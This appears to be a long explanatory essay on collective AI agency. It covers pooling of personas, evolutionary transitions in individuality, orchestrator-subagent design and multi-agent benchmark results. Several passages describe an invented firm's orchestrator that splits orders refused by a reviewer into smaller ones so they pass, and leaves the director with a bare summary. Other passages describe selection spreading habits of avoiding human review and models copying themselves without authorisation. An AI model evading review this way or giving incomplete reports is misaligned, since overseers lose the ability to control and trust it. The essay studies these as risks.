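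An invented example shows how linear and logarithmic pooling differ. Two buying agents can split an order between the suppliers Hale and Pike, give it all to Hale, or give it all to Pike. Both put 60% on splitting. One puts 39.99% on Hale and 0.01% on Pike, and the other does the reverse. Linear pooling with equal weights gives 60% to splitting and 20% to each supplier alone. Each agent then has a 20% chance of an outcome it had put at 0.01%, and its expected score drops from −0.67 to −2.33. Logarithmic pooling raises both agents' scores to −0.60. It gives about 1% to each supplier alone and 97.9% to splitting, so the combined agent favours splitting far more strongly than either member does.

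Lee and colleagues prove that this kind of gain for every member is possible with three or more outcomes but never with only two, because moving the result towards one member's view then moves it away from the other's. Linear pooling never produces such a gain. They liken it to random dictatorship, the rule under which the simulated countries had no stable goal. They also show that with some sets of parts, at least one part loses whatever the weights. An agent can also gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses, so managers who check that each department benefits from integration could miss harm to a part of that department.

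Lee and colleagues apply the theory to AI safety by considering a language model's personas. Under the theory's assumptions, if training strengthens a benevolent persona while keeping the model's overall behaviour close to what it was, something must compensate, and an opposing persona can gain weight. They suggest that this explains the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful can make the opposite character easier to bring out. They prove that, for a given small change to the model, drawing out the opposing persona and then suppressing it reduces bad behaviour more than reinforcing the good one alone.

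The theory meets Kulveit's first requirement, since combining distributions produces another distribution, and splitting a part into compatible subparts leaves the whole unchanged. But it gives no way to tell which parts are real. Lee and colleagues prove that any such distribution can be split into any number of distinct parts, and they caution that the parts need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained model. Their rule for combining parts also fits networks that add up internal scores better than it fits firms, where components pass messages and act in turn. The theory's most important assumption is that an agent favours whatever it expects. This may be reasonable for a model whose predictions become its actions, but Orrin's demand forecaster can assign a high probability to running out of valves in March without preferring that outcome.

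## What biology says about how independent units become one individual

Theories of collective agency describe existing groups but don't explain how separate units come to form one. Biology offers an explanation, because this has happened several times in the history of life. Genes joined into chromosomes, and two kinds of microbe merged into the complex cell from which all plants and animals descend. Later, cells stayed together and became bodies, and some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry traced the growth of biological complexity to a small number of such events.

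Their list also included changes in how information passes between generations, such as the origin of language. Here, *major transition* means only an event in which independent units become parts of a new individual, which reproduces and undergoes selection as a whole. Nobody planned these transitions, and the units lost most of their independence. Several biologists, including Szathmáry, now ask whether AI could take part in another such transition.

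### From a cooperating group to an individual

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) divides the process into two steps. Independent units first form a group whose members cooperate. The group then becomes an integrated whole as its members take on different tasks, coordinate by signals and lose the ability to reproduce alone. Many groups cooperate for millions of years without becoming integrated in this way.

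West and colleagues define a transition as complete when two conditions hold. First, the units are mutually dependent, which means that units that could once reproduce alone can now do so only as part of the larger unit. Second, conflict inside the group is slight enough for biologists to treat the whole as one organism that maximises its own reproduction. Honeybee colonies meet both conditions. Cellular slime moulds meet neither, because their cells live alone until conditions become harsh, and some cells cheat when the group forms. *Melipona* bees fail only the second, because between 5% and 14% of individuals compete to become queens, which is wasteful for the colony. West and colleagues judge that humans, like slime moulds, meet neither condition.

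Cooperation is easier to explain than the absence of conflict. Suppose an animal can either raise *C* offspring of its own or help its mother raise *B* more. Helping can evolve if *r*ₕ*B* > *r*ₒ*C*, where *r*ₕ is the animal's relatedness to the young it would help and *r*ₒ is its relatedness to its own offspring. If the mother mates for life with one male, the young are full siblings and both numbers equal ½. Whatever produces the most young is then best for both the helper and the colony. If the mother mates with many males, most of the young are half-siblings and *r*ₕ falls to ¼. Helping then benefits the helper only if *B* is more than twice *C*, but it benefits the colony whenever *B* exceeds *C*, so their interests conflict when *B* is between *C* and 2*C*.

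The evidence closely fits this reasoning. Bodies whose cells can't live apart have evolved only where daughter cells stay together after division, so all the cells are clones. Insect societies have evolved only where offspring stay to help a parent that reproduces asexually or mates for life. West and colleagues conclude that a bigger benefit from cooperation can't make up for lower relatedness.

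Some groups suppress their internal conflicts. For example, honeybee workers destroy eggs that other workers lay, and legumes give more resources to the more cooperative bacteria in their roots. People often summarise major transitions as this kind of suppression, but West and colleagues argue that it played a limited part in transitions within a species, because most of the groups that became individuals formed in a way that left little conflict to suppress. They are less sure about partnerships between species.

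Division of labour is advantageous when doubling a unit's effort on one task more than doubles the benefit, or when two tasks interfere with each other. Some cyanobacteria, for example, have separate cells for photosynthesis and for capturing nitrogen, because the oxygen from photosynthesis destroys the enzyme that captures nitrogen. Extreme specialisation leads to dependence. In some termites, queens have lost the ability to feed or rear their own young, and workers have become unable to reproduce.

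Dependence can also grow by accident. When bacteria live inside a host in small asexual populations, they lose mildly useful genes by chance, and the host may evolve to perform the lost functions. A firm can lose a skill in a similar way when the last employee who has it retires. Such dependence isn't always permanent, since some parasites have lost their mitochondria, the parts that supply most complex cells with energy. West and colleagues note that there is almost no research on why particular abilities disappear.

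They also warn against treating self-sacrifice as a sign of a transition. Some bacteria burst and die to release substances that reduce competition, yet they remain separate organisms. Reports of self-sacrifice among OpenAI's agents in July 2026 are therefore weak evidence that those agents had become one individual.

### Selection at two levels

Selection can favour one trait within groups and the opposite trait between them. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price developed in the early 1970s, separates the two effects. Let *z* equal 1 for a cooperator and 0 for anyone else, and let *w* be an individual's number of offspring. For groups of equal size, the change in the overall share of cooperators is:

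Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) / *w̄* + E[Cov(*w*, *z*)] / *w̄*

Here *Z* is a group's share of cooperators, *W* is its average number of offspring per member, and *w̄* is the average for the whole population. The first term is positive if groups with more cooperators produce more offspring per member. The second term is the same comparison between individuals within each group, averaged across groups. It is negative if cooperators have fewer offspring than other members of their group.

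Suppose two groups have ten members each, with 80% cooperators in one and 20% in the other. Each member has 1 offspring plus 3 times the fraction of cooperators in its group, but cooperators have 0.5 fewer. Offspring are the same type as their parent.

| | First group | Second group | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.9 | 1.1 | |
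| Offspring per non-cooperator | 3.4 | 1.6 | |
| Total offspring | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 77.3% | 14.7% | 56.4% |

The cooperators' share falls within each group but rises in the whole population, because the group with more cooperators grows faster. The groups average 3.0 and 1.5 offspring per member, so the covariance between a group's share of cooperators and its average offspring is 0.225. Dividing by the population average of 2.25 offspring gives +0.100. Within each group, the covariance between being a cooperator and number of offspring is −0.08, which gives −0.036 when divided by 2.25. The sum is +0.064, which is the rise in the cooperators' share from 50% to 56.4%.

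The gain doesn't last if the groups just keep growing. Under the same rules, cooperators reach about 65% after three generations and then start to decline, because the second group has become too small to affect the overall percentage much and non-cooperators are still gaining inside the first. Cooperators stay common only if new differences between groups keep arising, for example when a few members of successful groups found new ones. The equation only adds up these effects, and it can't be used to predict whether groups will reproduce in this way.

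### Groups that reproduce because of their surroundings

It is hard to explain how groups first come to reproduce. Biologists would normally explain something as complicated as reproduction by natural selection, but selection among groups requires groups that already reproduce. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes a solution called *ecological scaffolding*, in which the environment at first does for groups what they can't do for themselves.

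His example is a pond in which microbes can get enough oxygen only at the surface, where they need reeds to cling to. A single cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat, which eventually becomes too heavy and sinks. Cells from another mat then drift over to the empty reed and start a new one. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats separate, and when one mat dies, another's offspring can take its place. The offspring resemble their parent because they descend from its cells. Selection therefore acts on mats as well as on cells, even though the cells have no ability to form an organism. A cell type that grows slowly but makes a long-lasting mat can outlast one that grows fast and sinks its mat early.

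Rainey reports an experiment that imposed the same arrangement on two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which were genetically identical except that one glowed green and the other red. His colleagues filled 60 wells of a plate with equal mixtures of the two, which looked yellow. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to yellow and started two new communities from each, using about 100 cells for each new one. In a control, they chose the 30 survivors at random. The green strain grew slightly faster, and after 35 rounds it had taken over every control community. Yellow communities persisted where the researchers selected for colour.

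So selection among groups can overcome selection among cells, even when the cells have no tendency to cooperate. Rainey predicts that continued selection would favour mutations that make a community's offspring resemble it more reliably, for instance by making red and green cells stick together. Once a community has such mechanisms, it no longer needs the experimenter. The 35 rounds didn't reach that point, and he supports the prediction mainly with mathematical models.

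*Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (Hammerschmidt and colleagues, 2014) reports a further experiment with mats of the same species. Some mutants make a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface of a liquid. Cheats, which have stopped making the glue, grow faster and weaken the mat but can't form one themselves. The researchers compared two ways of starting new mats over ten rounds of group reproduction. In one, they started each new mat from cheats, so a mat left descendants only if it produced cheats that later gave rise to glue-makers again. In the other, they removed the cheats and started each new mat from glue-makers.

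When mats reproduced through the cheats, which had threatened the group, the mats became better at producing new mats while their cells became worse at multiplying. The group's success was therefore no longer tied to the success of its individual cells. A genetic switch between the two cell types also evolved. Neither change happened when the researchers removed the cheats.

Experiments with yeast show how far such changes can go. Ratcliff and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, grew ten populations of baker's yeast and each day transferred only the cells that sank fastest. Within 60 days, snowflake-shaped clusters had taken over all ten. A cluster forms because new cells stay attached to their mothers, and it reproduces when a branch breaks off. Rainey notes that genes that control the death of single cells now help clusters break apart. Bozdag and colleagues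 (2023), in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, continued the selection for 600 daily rounds. Clusters that used oxygen stayed microscopic, while those that grew without using it became about 20,000 times larger, making them visible to the naked eye, and about 10,000 times tougher.

Such changes make reversal harder. At first, taking away the reeds or the experimenter would return the cells to their old way of life. After many generations of selection on groups, the cells have traits that work well inside a group but badly outside it, such as the slower multiplication in Hammerschmidt's mats, and the group may reproduce without the scaffold. In all these experiments, though, people decided which groups would survive. The experiments are therefore a fair model of a company deciding which AI systems to keep, but poor evidence that groups start to reproduce without such a selector,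 although the pond example suggests how they might.

### People and AI as a new individual

In a 2023 paper, Rainey applies scaffolding to people and AI by imagining a society with a deliberately simple rule. Everyone must carry an AI device, and each child receives one with algorithms copied from those of the parents. Because children also inherit their parents' genes, the pairing of person and device would pass from one generation to the next. Pairs that worked well together would leave more descendants, and selection would gradually make each half more dependent on the other. Rainey thinks this could happen soon and unintentionally, and worries that someone could also engineer it maliciously.

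Rainey and Michael Hochberg developed the idea in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists the early signs they see: AI influences people's choice of partner and their access to jobs and education, people and AI shape each other's behaviour, and people find it harder to function without AI. They imagine an individual in which humans would provide reproduction and energy and AI would handle information. Hochberg considers such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since earlier transitions also involved a loss of autonomy and led to stable forms of life. But that stability gives little reassurance about what would happen to the people who became parts of the new individual.

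These early signs show that people and AI influence each other, but not that any composite of the two reproduces. Rainey addresses this in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), which is about components that arise inside a lineage instead of joining from outside. One example is a duplicated gene, which normally remains part of the organism. Another is a transmissible cancer, such as the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils, which begins as an animal's own cells, escapes its control, and spreads from host to host as a separate line of descent. AI also comes from within, since people make it. Rainey argues that this makes a transition easy to miss, because the new component looks like a tool.

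Rainey distinguishes three routes. AI systems might persist and change the conditions of human evolution without reproducing; they might form evolving lineages of their own and become partners of humans; or parents might pass them on to children as part of human development. Only the last two could produce a new individual in the full sense. He says that contemporary language models broadly fit the first route, so under his own theory they have not completed a transition. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) also stresses that the paper sets out conditions and makes no prediction.

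### Firms that could copy themselves

The part of Rainey's argument closest to gradual integration concerns businesses, which vary and compete but rarely produce new businesses that resemble them. Schönfeldt's short conference abstract with preliminary results, *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, attributes this to the large amount of resources needed to train people and transfer an organisation's structure. If much of a firm's knowledge and routine sits in AI agents, copying the firm takes few resources. Someone could start a second firm with the same agents and hire people for whatever the agents can't do.

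A software vendor could provide the scaffold. Suppose it runs connected systems like Orrin's at sixty wholesalers. Each year it drops the thirty configurations that earned the lowest margins and copies each of the other thirty, including its shared memory, to two firms. This is the same procedure as in the yellow-bacteria experiment, except that it selects for profit instead of colour. If the systems that keep their orders away from human reviewers also earn slightly more, that behaviour will spread, even though the vendor selects only for margins.

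Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people according to how well they follow the AI's routines. He compares this with the origin of the complex cell from two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Evolutionary theory does not guarantee that the partner that started the process will end up in charge, and people could be left in the mitochondrion's position.

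Parts of a new individual also tend to become simpler. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) observes that a clever part may be more useful to the whole but is harder to control. Insects in specialised castes have smaller brains, and cells in tissues can't survive alone. At Orrin, the equivalent would be a component that the orchestrator gives only the information it needs for one narrow step, or a purchasing manager whose job has shrunk to clicking "approve". Neither could easily recognise or resist what the whole system was doing.

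Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues treat human culture as an exception. Language lets groups coordinate faster than genes can change, and they count it as arguably a major transition. West and colleagues leave language out of their analysis and deny that humans have made a transition in individuality. But culture has produced no discrete super-organism. People belong to several overlapping groups and move between them, so institutions have to work with individuals who remain clever and have their own aims. Connected AI might also stop short of forming a super-organism, since a general-purpose model that serves many firms at once is more like a person with several employers than a liver cell.

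### Evolvable AI and its critics

Szathmáry's concern also applies to AI that doesn't merge with people. In April 2026, he, Viktor Müller and Luc Steels published a paper on *evolvable AI*. Its abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines this as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems get copied. In their "ecosystem" scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment and whatever spreads best becomes common. They argue that this reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple digital systems.

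*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why he and his colleagues don't consider breeding AI safe either. Any imperfect control over reproduction selects for traits that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Farmers could breed cattle for meat or milk without making them better at escaping, but developers breed AI for intelligence, which may help it escape. A system also doesn't need to be very intelligent to do harm. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the behaviour of mammals without having a mind.

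The philosopher Maarten Boudry replies that today's AI is domesticated. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that the evolutionary methods now in use let people define the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. *What Does AI Want?* adds Eric Drexler's point that selection in AI development acts on parameters and training procedures, not on whole systems that struggle to survive. It also cites Drexler's observation that many AI systems are loose collections of models that start up for a brief task and then disappear. Boudry sees no reason for systems without a long history of selection for survival to have the stubborn, self-protective goals of animals. He does support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, so the dispute is mainly about how close the danger is.

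In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that models have already copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers. They concede that this ability didn't evolve, but say it could let evolution start. They also argue that developers of complex systems can test only outward behaviour and may miss rare failures. Boudry accepts this, and notes that dog breeders also worked without knowing about genes.

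Boudry's argument is strong against the idea that current systems must have a survival instinct. It is weaker against unintended selection, because breeders often get traits they never asked for along with the ones they wanted. The vendor with sixty wholesalers, for example, fully controls reproduction but still spreads a habit of avoiding review.

### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

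The theory of major transitions doesn't require genes or cells. *Origins of evolutionary transitions* (Clarke, 2014) describes the process in terms that don't depend on any particular material, so we can ask the same questions about a connected AI system that biologists ask about a colony.

| Condition for a transition | Connected AI systems such as Orrin's |
|---|---|
| Wholes vary and some do better than others | Holds, since firms connect different tools in different ways |
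| Wholes produce new wholes | Rare, although a vendor or a parent company can copy a configuration |
| New wholes inherit the arrangement | Partly, since software copies exactly but staff, suppliers and customers differ |
| Parts can reproduce only within the whole | Doesn't hold, since vendors supply the same models to many other firms |
| Parts have little conflict with one another | Often holds, but through design and not through shared descent |

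The usual objection is that people design AI systems and that few of these systems reproduce as wholes with inherited variation. Organisations do copy whatever works, so success can spread without biological reproduction, but this is much more true of tools and practices than of whole systems. A competitor that hears about Orrin's results will probably buy the same reviewer rather than copy Orrin's memory, its orchestrator and all the connections between them.

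Microbes that pass only from a host to its offspring can spread only by helping the host reproduce, whereas microbes that jump between hosts can spread even if they harm individual hosts. West and colleagues report that several lineages of parasites became helpful partners as they lost the ability to jump. AI components mostly jump between firms. An AI purchasing agent, for example, becomes common because it appeals to software buyers, whether or not it serves a particular firm's long-term interests. As long as this is true, selection on whole systems will be weak because, in the terms of the Price equation, these groups of components leave few offspring of their own.

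Conflict between components, by contrast, may hardly be an obstacle for AI. Cells and insects had reproductive interests that evolution took a long time to bring into line, which is one reason why transitions are so rare. Orrin's forecaster has no offspring and nothing to gain from cheating, so an engineer can connect it to other components in an afternoon. Copies of one model resemble a group of clones, but only loosely, because clones cooperate as a result of selection for helping relatives, and training doesn't necessarily give a model any tendency to help its copies.

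Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) holds that AI already has the ingredients of evolution, since people copy models and reuse the variants that perform well. But it also says that growing scale and teams of cooperating agents occur in ordinary evolution, and that they aren't yet evidence of a major transition. That seems right about whole systems.

Evolution could still happen inside one of them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking an agent system for five properties: it can create new instances, its prompts or memories persist and get passed on, it has ways of varying them, something selects among the variants, and it can act on the outside world. Orrin's system has all of these except the ability to create new instances, because its orchestrator adapts old plans that finished on time and its purchasing agent deals with suppliers.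 Software that automatically searches for better scaffolds would add another round of variation and selection.

In that case, the plans are what vary and multiply, and the firm is only their environment. Plans that avoid human approval can become common without a major transition. Nor would a completed transition guarantee a mind, since Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats what makes something an evolutionary individual and what makes it a cognitive one as separate questions. A manager worried about Orrin's shrinking orders would therefore learn more from tracing which plans the orchestrator reuses, and why, than from asking whether the firm has become an organism.

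## How orchestration gathers planning and memory in one place

Orrin's orchestrator can reuse plans because it keeps a record of how earlier ones turned out. The other components mostly receive information about their own parts of the work. This keeps them simple and cheap, but it also concentrates most of what an agent needs in the orchestrator: a goal, an overview of the situation and the ability to plan. The other components mainly supply the means to act.

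### One cycle at Orrin

On Monday morning the director types the usual instruction to keep shortages under two per cent and protect the margin. Only the orchestrator receives this instruction, which it reads alongside the stock figures and its record of past plans.

The orchestrator then splits the job. It gets next month's demand from the forecaster, finds that 40 parts could run short, and plans orders for them. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the next step formally. An orchestrator observes the state of the whole job and chooses an action, such as creating a *subagent* to handle one piece of the work. It specifies the subagent's role, model, tools and local context (*r*, *m*, *τ*, *c*). The local context is the text the subagent starts with. Orrin already has its components, so its orchestrator mainly chooses the tools and the context. The purchasing agent gets the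 list of 40 parts, the delivery dates and permission to spend £20,000. It can look up suppliers in the shared memory, but it doesn't see the new prices or the margin target.

An agent's permissions often depend on its role. The subagents in *MS-Eval* (2026) include an explorer that can only read files and databases, and a coder that can write files and run commands. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system for long research questions, the software changes an agent's role with each assignment, along with its instructions, tools and access to a shared message board. The same agent can browse the web for one task and review another agent's work in the next, so someone who inspected it during the first task would learn little about what it could do in the second.

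At Orrin the purchasing agent now emails suppliers and reads their replies in full. The orchestrator receives none of this correspondence, only a report that 37 orders went out and that the reviewer stopped three. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a similar arrangement in which a model can direct a swarm of subagents. Each subagent keeps its own working memory and returns only the results that matter for the task, so the orchestrator has an overview of all the work but little detail about any part of it.

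An orchestrator's view can also have serious gaps. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, built a customer-service system in which only the orchestrator talked to the customer and only a database agent could use tools. The orchestrator planned without seeing the tools' technical descriptions. When it ordered a change to a record, the database agent failed to execute the order exactly as written about three-quarters of the time.

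Next, the orchestrator combines the results. It is the only component that has the forecast, the prices and the three refusals together. Gao and colleagues found that an AI judge consistently scored models lower for combining results than for splitting up tasks or assigning them.

The orchestrator then records in its memory that the three refused orders were each worth more than £900 and that the smaller ones went through within a day. Next, it decides whether to continue. Projected shortages are still 2.3%, so it starts another round and splits the refused orders into smaller ones. That lowers the figure to 1.8%, and the orchestrator stops and sends the director a summary.

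The reviewer checked the smaller orders one at a time, with no information that they replaced the ones it had refused. The purchasing agent placed them without receiving the reason for their size, and the director learned only that shortages were below two per cent. The orchestrator was the only component with enough information to turn a refusal in one round into a different plan in the next, so it is the most likely controlling layer in a system of this kind.

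### Writing, training or searching for an orchestrator

Programmers probably write the loop by hand for most orchestrators in use today. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven scaffolds, most of them for programming, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. All eleven ran on hand-written loops rather than the general-purpose libraries that vendors sell for building agents. The amount of orchestration varied widely. Aider has none by design, while Claude Code lets agents start further agents.

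A hand-written orchestrator is usually a language model. The code determines which actions it can take, and written advice guides its choice among them. The instructions in *MS-Eval*, for example, recommend using three coders in parallel for three independent monthly summaries. Anyone at Orrin could read a rule like that and change it if they disagreed.

Moonshot instead trained its orchestrator by reinforcement learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other industrial system in its pool whose developer disclosed doing this. During training, Moonshot froze the subagents and updated only the orchestrator, because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which subagents worked well, so it is hard to know which to reward. The frozen subagents' outputs become part of the environment in which the orchestrator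 learns.

The reward has three parts:

*r* = λ₁*r*(parallel) + λ₂*r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

The first part rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because otherwise it tends to do everything through a single agent, a failure called "serial collapse". The orchestrator could exploit that reward by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the middle part rewards subtasks that subagents finish. The last part measures how well the system solves the whole task. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only performance on the whole task counts.

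Moonshot also limits the orchestrator's time by counting *critical steps*, which favours sensible division of work. At each stage, these are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. Suppose Orrin's orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents that need 4, 6 and 10 steps. The stage takes 1 + 10 = 11 critical steps, although the system takes 21 steps in total. Splitting the longest job into two halves of five steps each reduces the count to 7. Adding a fourth subagent with a trivial task instead would leave it at 11.

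The K2.5 swarm could use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives limits of 300 and 4,000 for its successor, K2.6, and describes the swarm as an organisation "not designed by humans". That is true of how the swarm divides the work in each job, but people chose the reward, the training tasks and the limits.

Automated search over scaffolds goes further, because it changes the program around the model as well as the decisions inside it. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune had a language model write new agent designs as code, test them and add them to an archive that later designs could build on. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) applies a similar method to itself. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement, but it relies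 on tests instead of proofs. It takes a coding agent from its archive, modifies the agent's code, tests the result and keeps it if it differs in an interesting way. Because modifying an agent is a programming task, an agent that programs better may also be better at improving itself.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the performance of all its descendants, because the agent with the best test score isn't always the best one to build on. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the program that the system can edit includes the procedure that proposes improvements, so the system can also change how it searches. Orrin's staff would struggle to predict what an orchestrator found this way would do, though they could still read its code.

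### Selection on the score of the whole

Training and search optimise the results of a whole system, so they can favour combinations that nobody would choose by testing the parts separately. Suppose Orrin has two versions of its purchasing agent and two of its reviewer. On separate tests, the cautious agent and the strict reviewer each score 90, while the bold agent and the lenient reviewer each score 80. The table shows the percentage of weekly jobs that each pair completes on time and within policy.

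| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious purchasing agent | 60 | 82 |
| Bold purchasing agent | 85 | 55 |

The cautious agent proposes few orders and the strict reviewer rejects some of them, so parts run out. The bold agent proposes too many orders, and the strict reviewer cuts them to about the right number. Someone who bought the best component of each kind would get the pair that scores 60, while a search on the overall score would find the pair that scores 85. That search would select for how well the two components fit together, which is a property of the combination, as with the actor and the critic.

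A search can also spread a habit of avoiding review without anyone choosing it, just as a vendor can by copying its most profitable systems. Training an orchestrator against frozen subagents carries a similar risk. If one subagent tends to slow the job down by stopping to ask a person for advice, plans that avoid that subagent will earn more reward. This is an inference from how the method works, not an observed result.

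There is some evidence that automated search can improve the scaffold, the software around a model, in ways that carry over to other models. Barbaste and colleagues describe a system by Lin and colleagues that started with a scaffold whose only tool was a command line and improved it automatically until it solved 71.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair. The improved scaffold also worked with models from other families. Tests of the separate parts traced the gains to tools, long-term memory and the code that sits between the model and its tools, while the rewritten instructions to the model did little by themselves. If a capability can move with a scaffold from one model to another, a habit of avoiding review might move with it too, and replacing the model wouldn't remove that habit.

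Selecting a whole system for its performance does not necessarily produce a lasting goal. A score on thousands of separate tasks rewards the system for finishing each one, but not for doing anything during one task that helps with the next. The argument for lasting goals depends on further premises about memory and the length of the jobs that people assign.

### When more agents help

Companies have reported large gains from orchestration. Yang and Shi cite Anthropic's June 2025 account of its multi-agent research system as an example, and note that such gains require many times as many tokens as a single agent uses. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and vendors usually charge by the token.) We can't tell from such a comparison whether the improvement comes from coordination or just from more computing.

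Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, who cite a fifteenfold rise in tokens from the same account, tried to separate the two. They gave single agents and teams the same prompts, tools and total number of steps, and ran 260 configurations with nine models on six benchmarks. Besides single agents, they tested teams with an orchestrator, teams of equals, hybrids, and teams whose members worked separately while a program joined their answers together. The results for teams with an orchestrator were:

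| Task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 56.8% | −50.3% |

Across all types of team and all six benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%. The financial questions were easy to divide, since one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. The crafting game was not as easy to divide. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object, whereas in a team one agent handled the recipe, a second checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third did work that mattered.

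Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. In their statistical model, the effect of more agents is 0.040 − 0.236*P*, where *P* is the single agent's success rate in standardised units. The effect reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%. But the 0.040 is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and varying it alone across that range would move the threshold from −0.31 to 0.66 in the same units. The general pattern, that teams help weak agents more than strong ones, is more believable than the exact figure. Today's models are also well ahead of those tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so teams should have even less room to help on the same tasks.

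Kim and colleagues also estimated that errors multiplied 17.2 times in teams whose members worked separately, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. They based these estimates on the extra tokens that failures of coordination consumed, so the gap is weaker evidence for a central checker than it may seem. When errors are measured by how many tasks went wrong, teams had only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many as single agents.

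Yang and Shi's experiment is the best test so far of whether the 45% rule applies when agents serve people. They registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 simulated conversations in which customers dealt with an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. Every agent in a team used the same model as the single agent it was compared with, and the team's output was limited based on how much the single agent had used. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and business and tied in the other, with an average loss of 28 percentage points in the main analysis. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. It also did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, which was the main reason to use a team.

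The experiment partly tested an orchestrator that lacked proper information about its tools. Yang and Shi acknowledge that the design didn't meet one of their own standards, and they built a fix but didn't rerun the experiment with it. The result is therefore weaker evidence about orchestration in general than the 28 points suggest. It may be quite relevant to firms like Orrin, which connect products from different vendors and could easily end up with an orchestrator that has the wrong information about what its components can do.

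Simpler methods often explain gains that researchers credit to teamwork among agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat one attempt by a single agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent made several attempts and a program combined the answers, for example by majority vote. In one of the nine studies, five agents answered separately and then debated. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time and the debate 71.5%, but a plain vote on the five answers before the debate reached 74.7%.

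Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that communication can't add information when all the agents have the same evidence. It may still help them reason, but so might more attempts. When the agents have different evidence, the answer can depend on all of it at once. Suppose three agents each see one coin toss and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. No single agent or pair can do better than guess, but an orchestrator that receives all three results can work out the answer.

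Tran and Kiela (2026) point out in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that passing information from one agent to another can lose some of it but never add any, which can also favour single agents. They gave single agents and teams the same amount of reasoning on questions that require several connected steps, and the single agents did as well or better. They expect teams to be competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long context.

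Moonshot's own results fit this prediction. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, K2.5 scored 60.6% alone and 78.4% as a swarm. But a single K2.5 agent that discarded its accumulated history when it ran out of room scored 74.9%. A single agent could therefore gain about 14 of the 18 points. On another search benchmark, the swarm reached the same quality in a third to less than a quarter of the time, and a firm might value that speed more than the last few points of accuracy.

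Controlled comparisons of single agents and teams have produced mixed results. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that, under similar computing limits, the best scores were 68.7% for repeated attempts by one agent, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for a mixture of different models. But *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) used automated search to improve both a team and a single agent, with equal numbers of model calls, and found that the team gained only 0.015 more, a difference well within chance. In web development tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose with larger teams.

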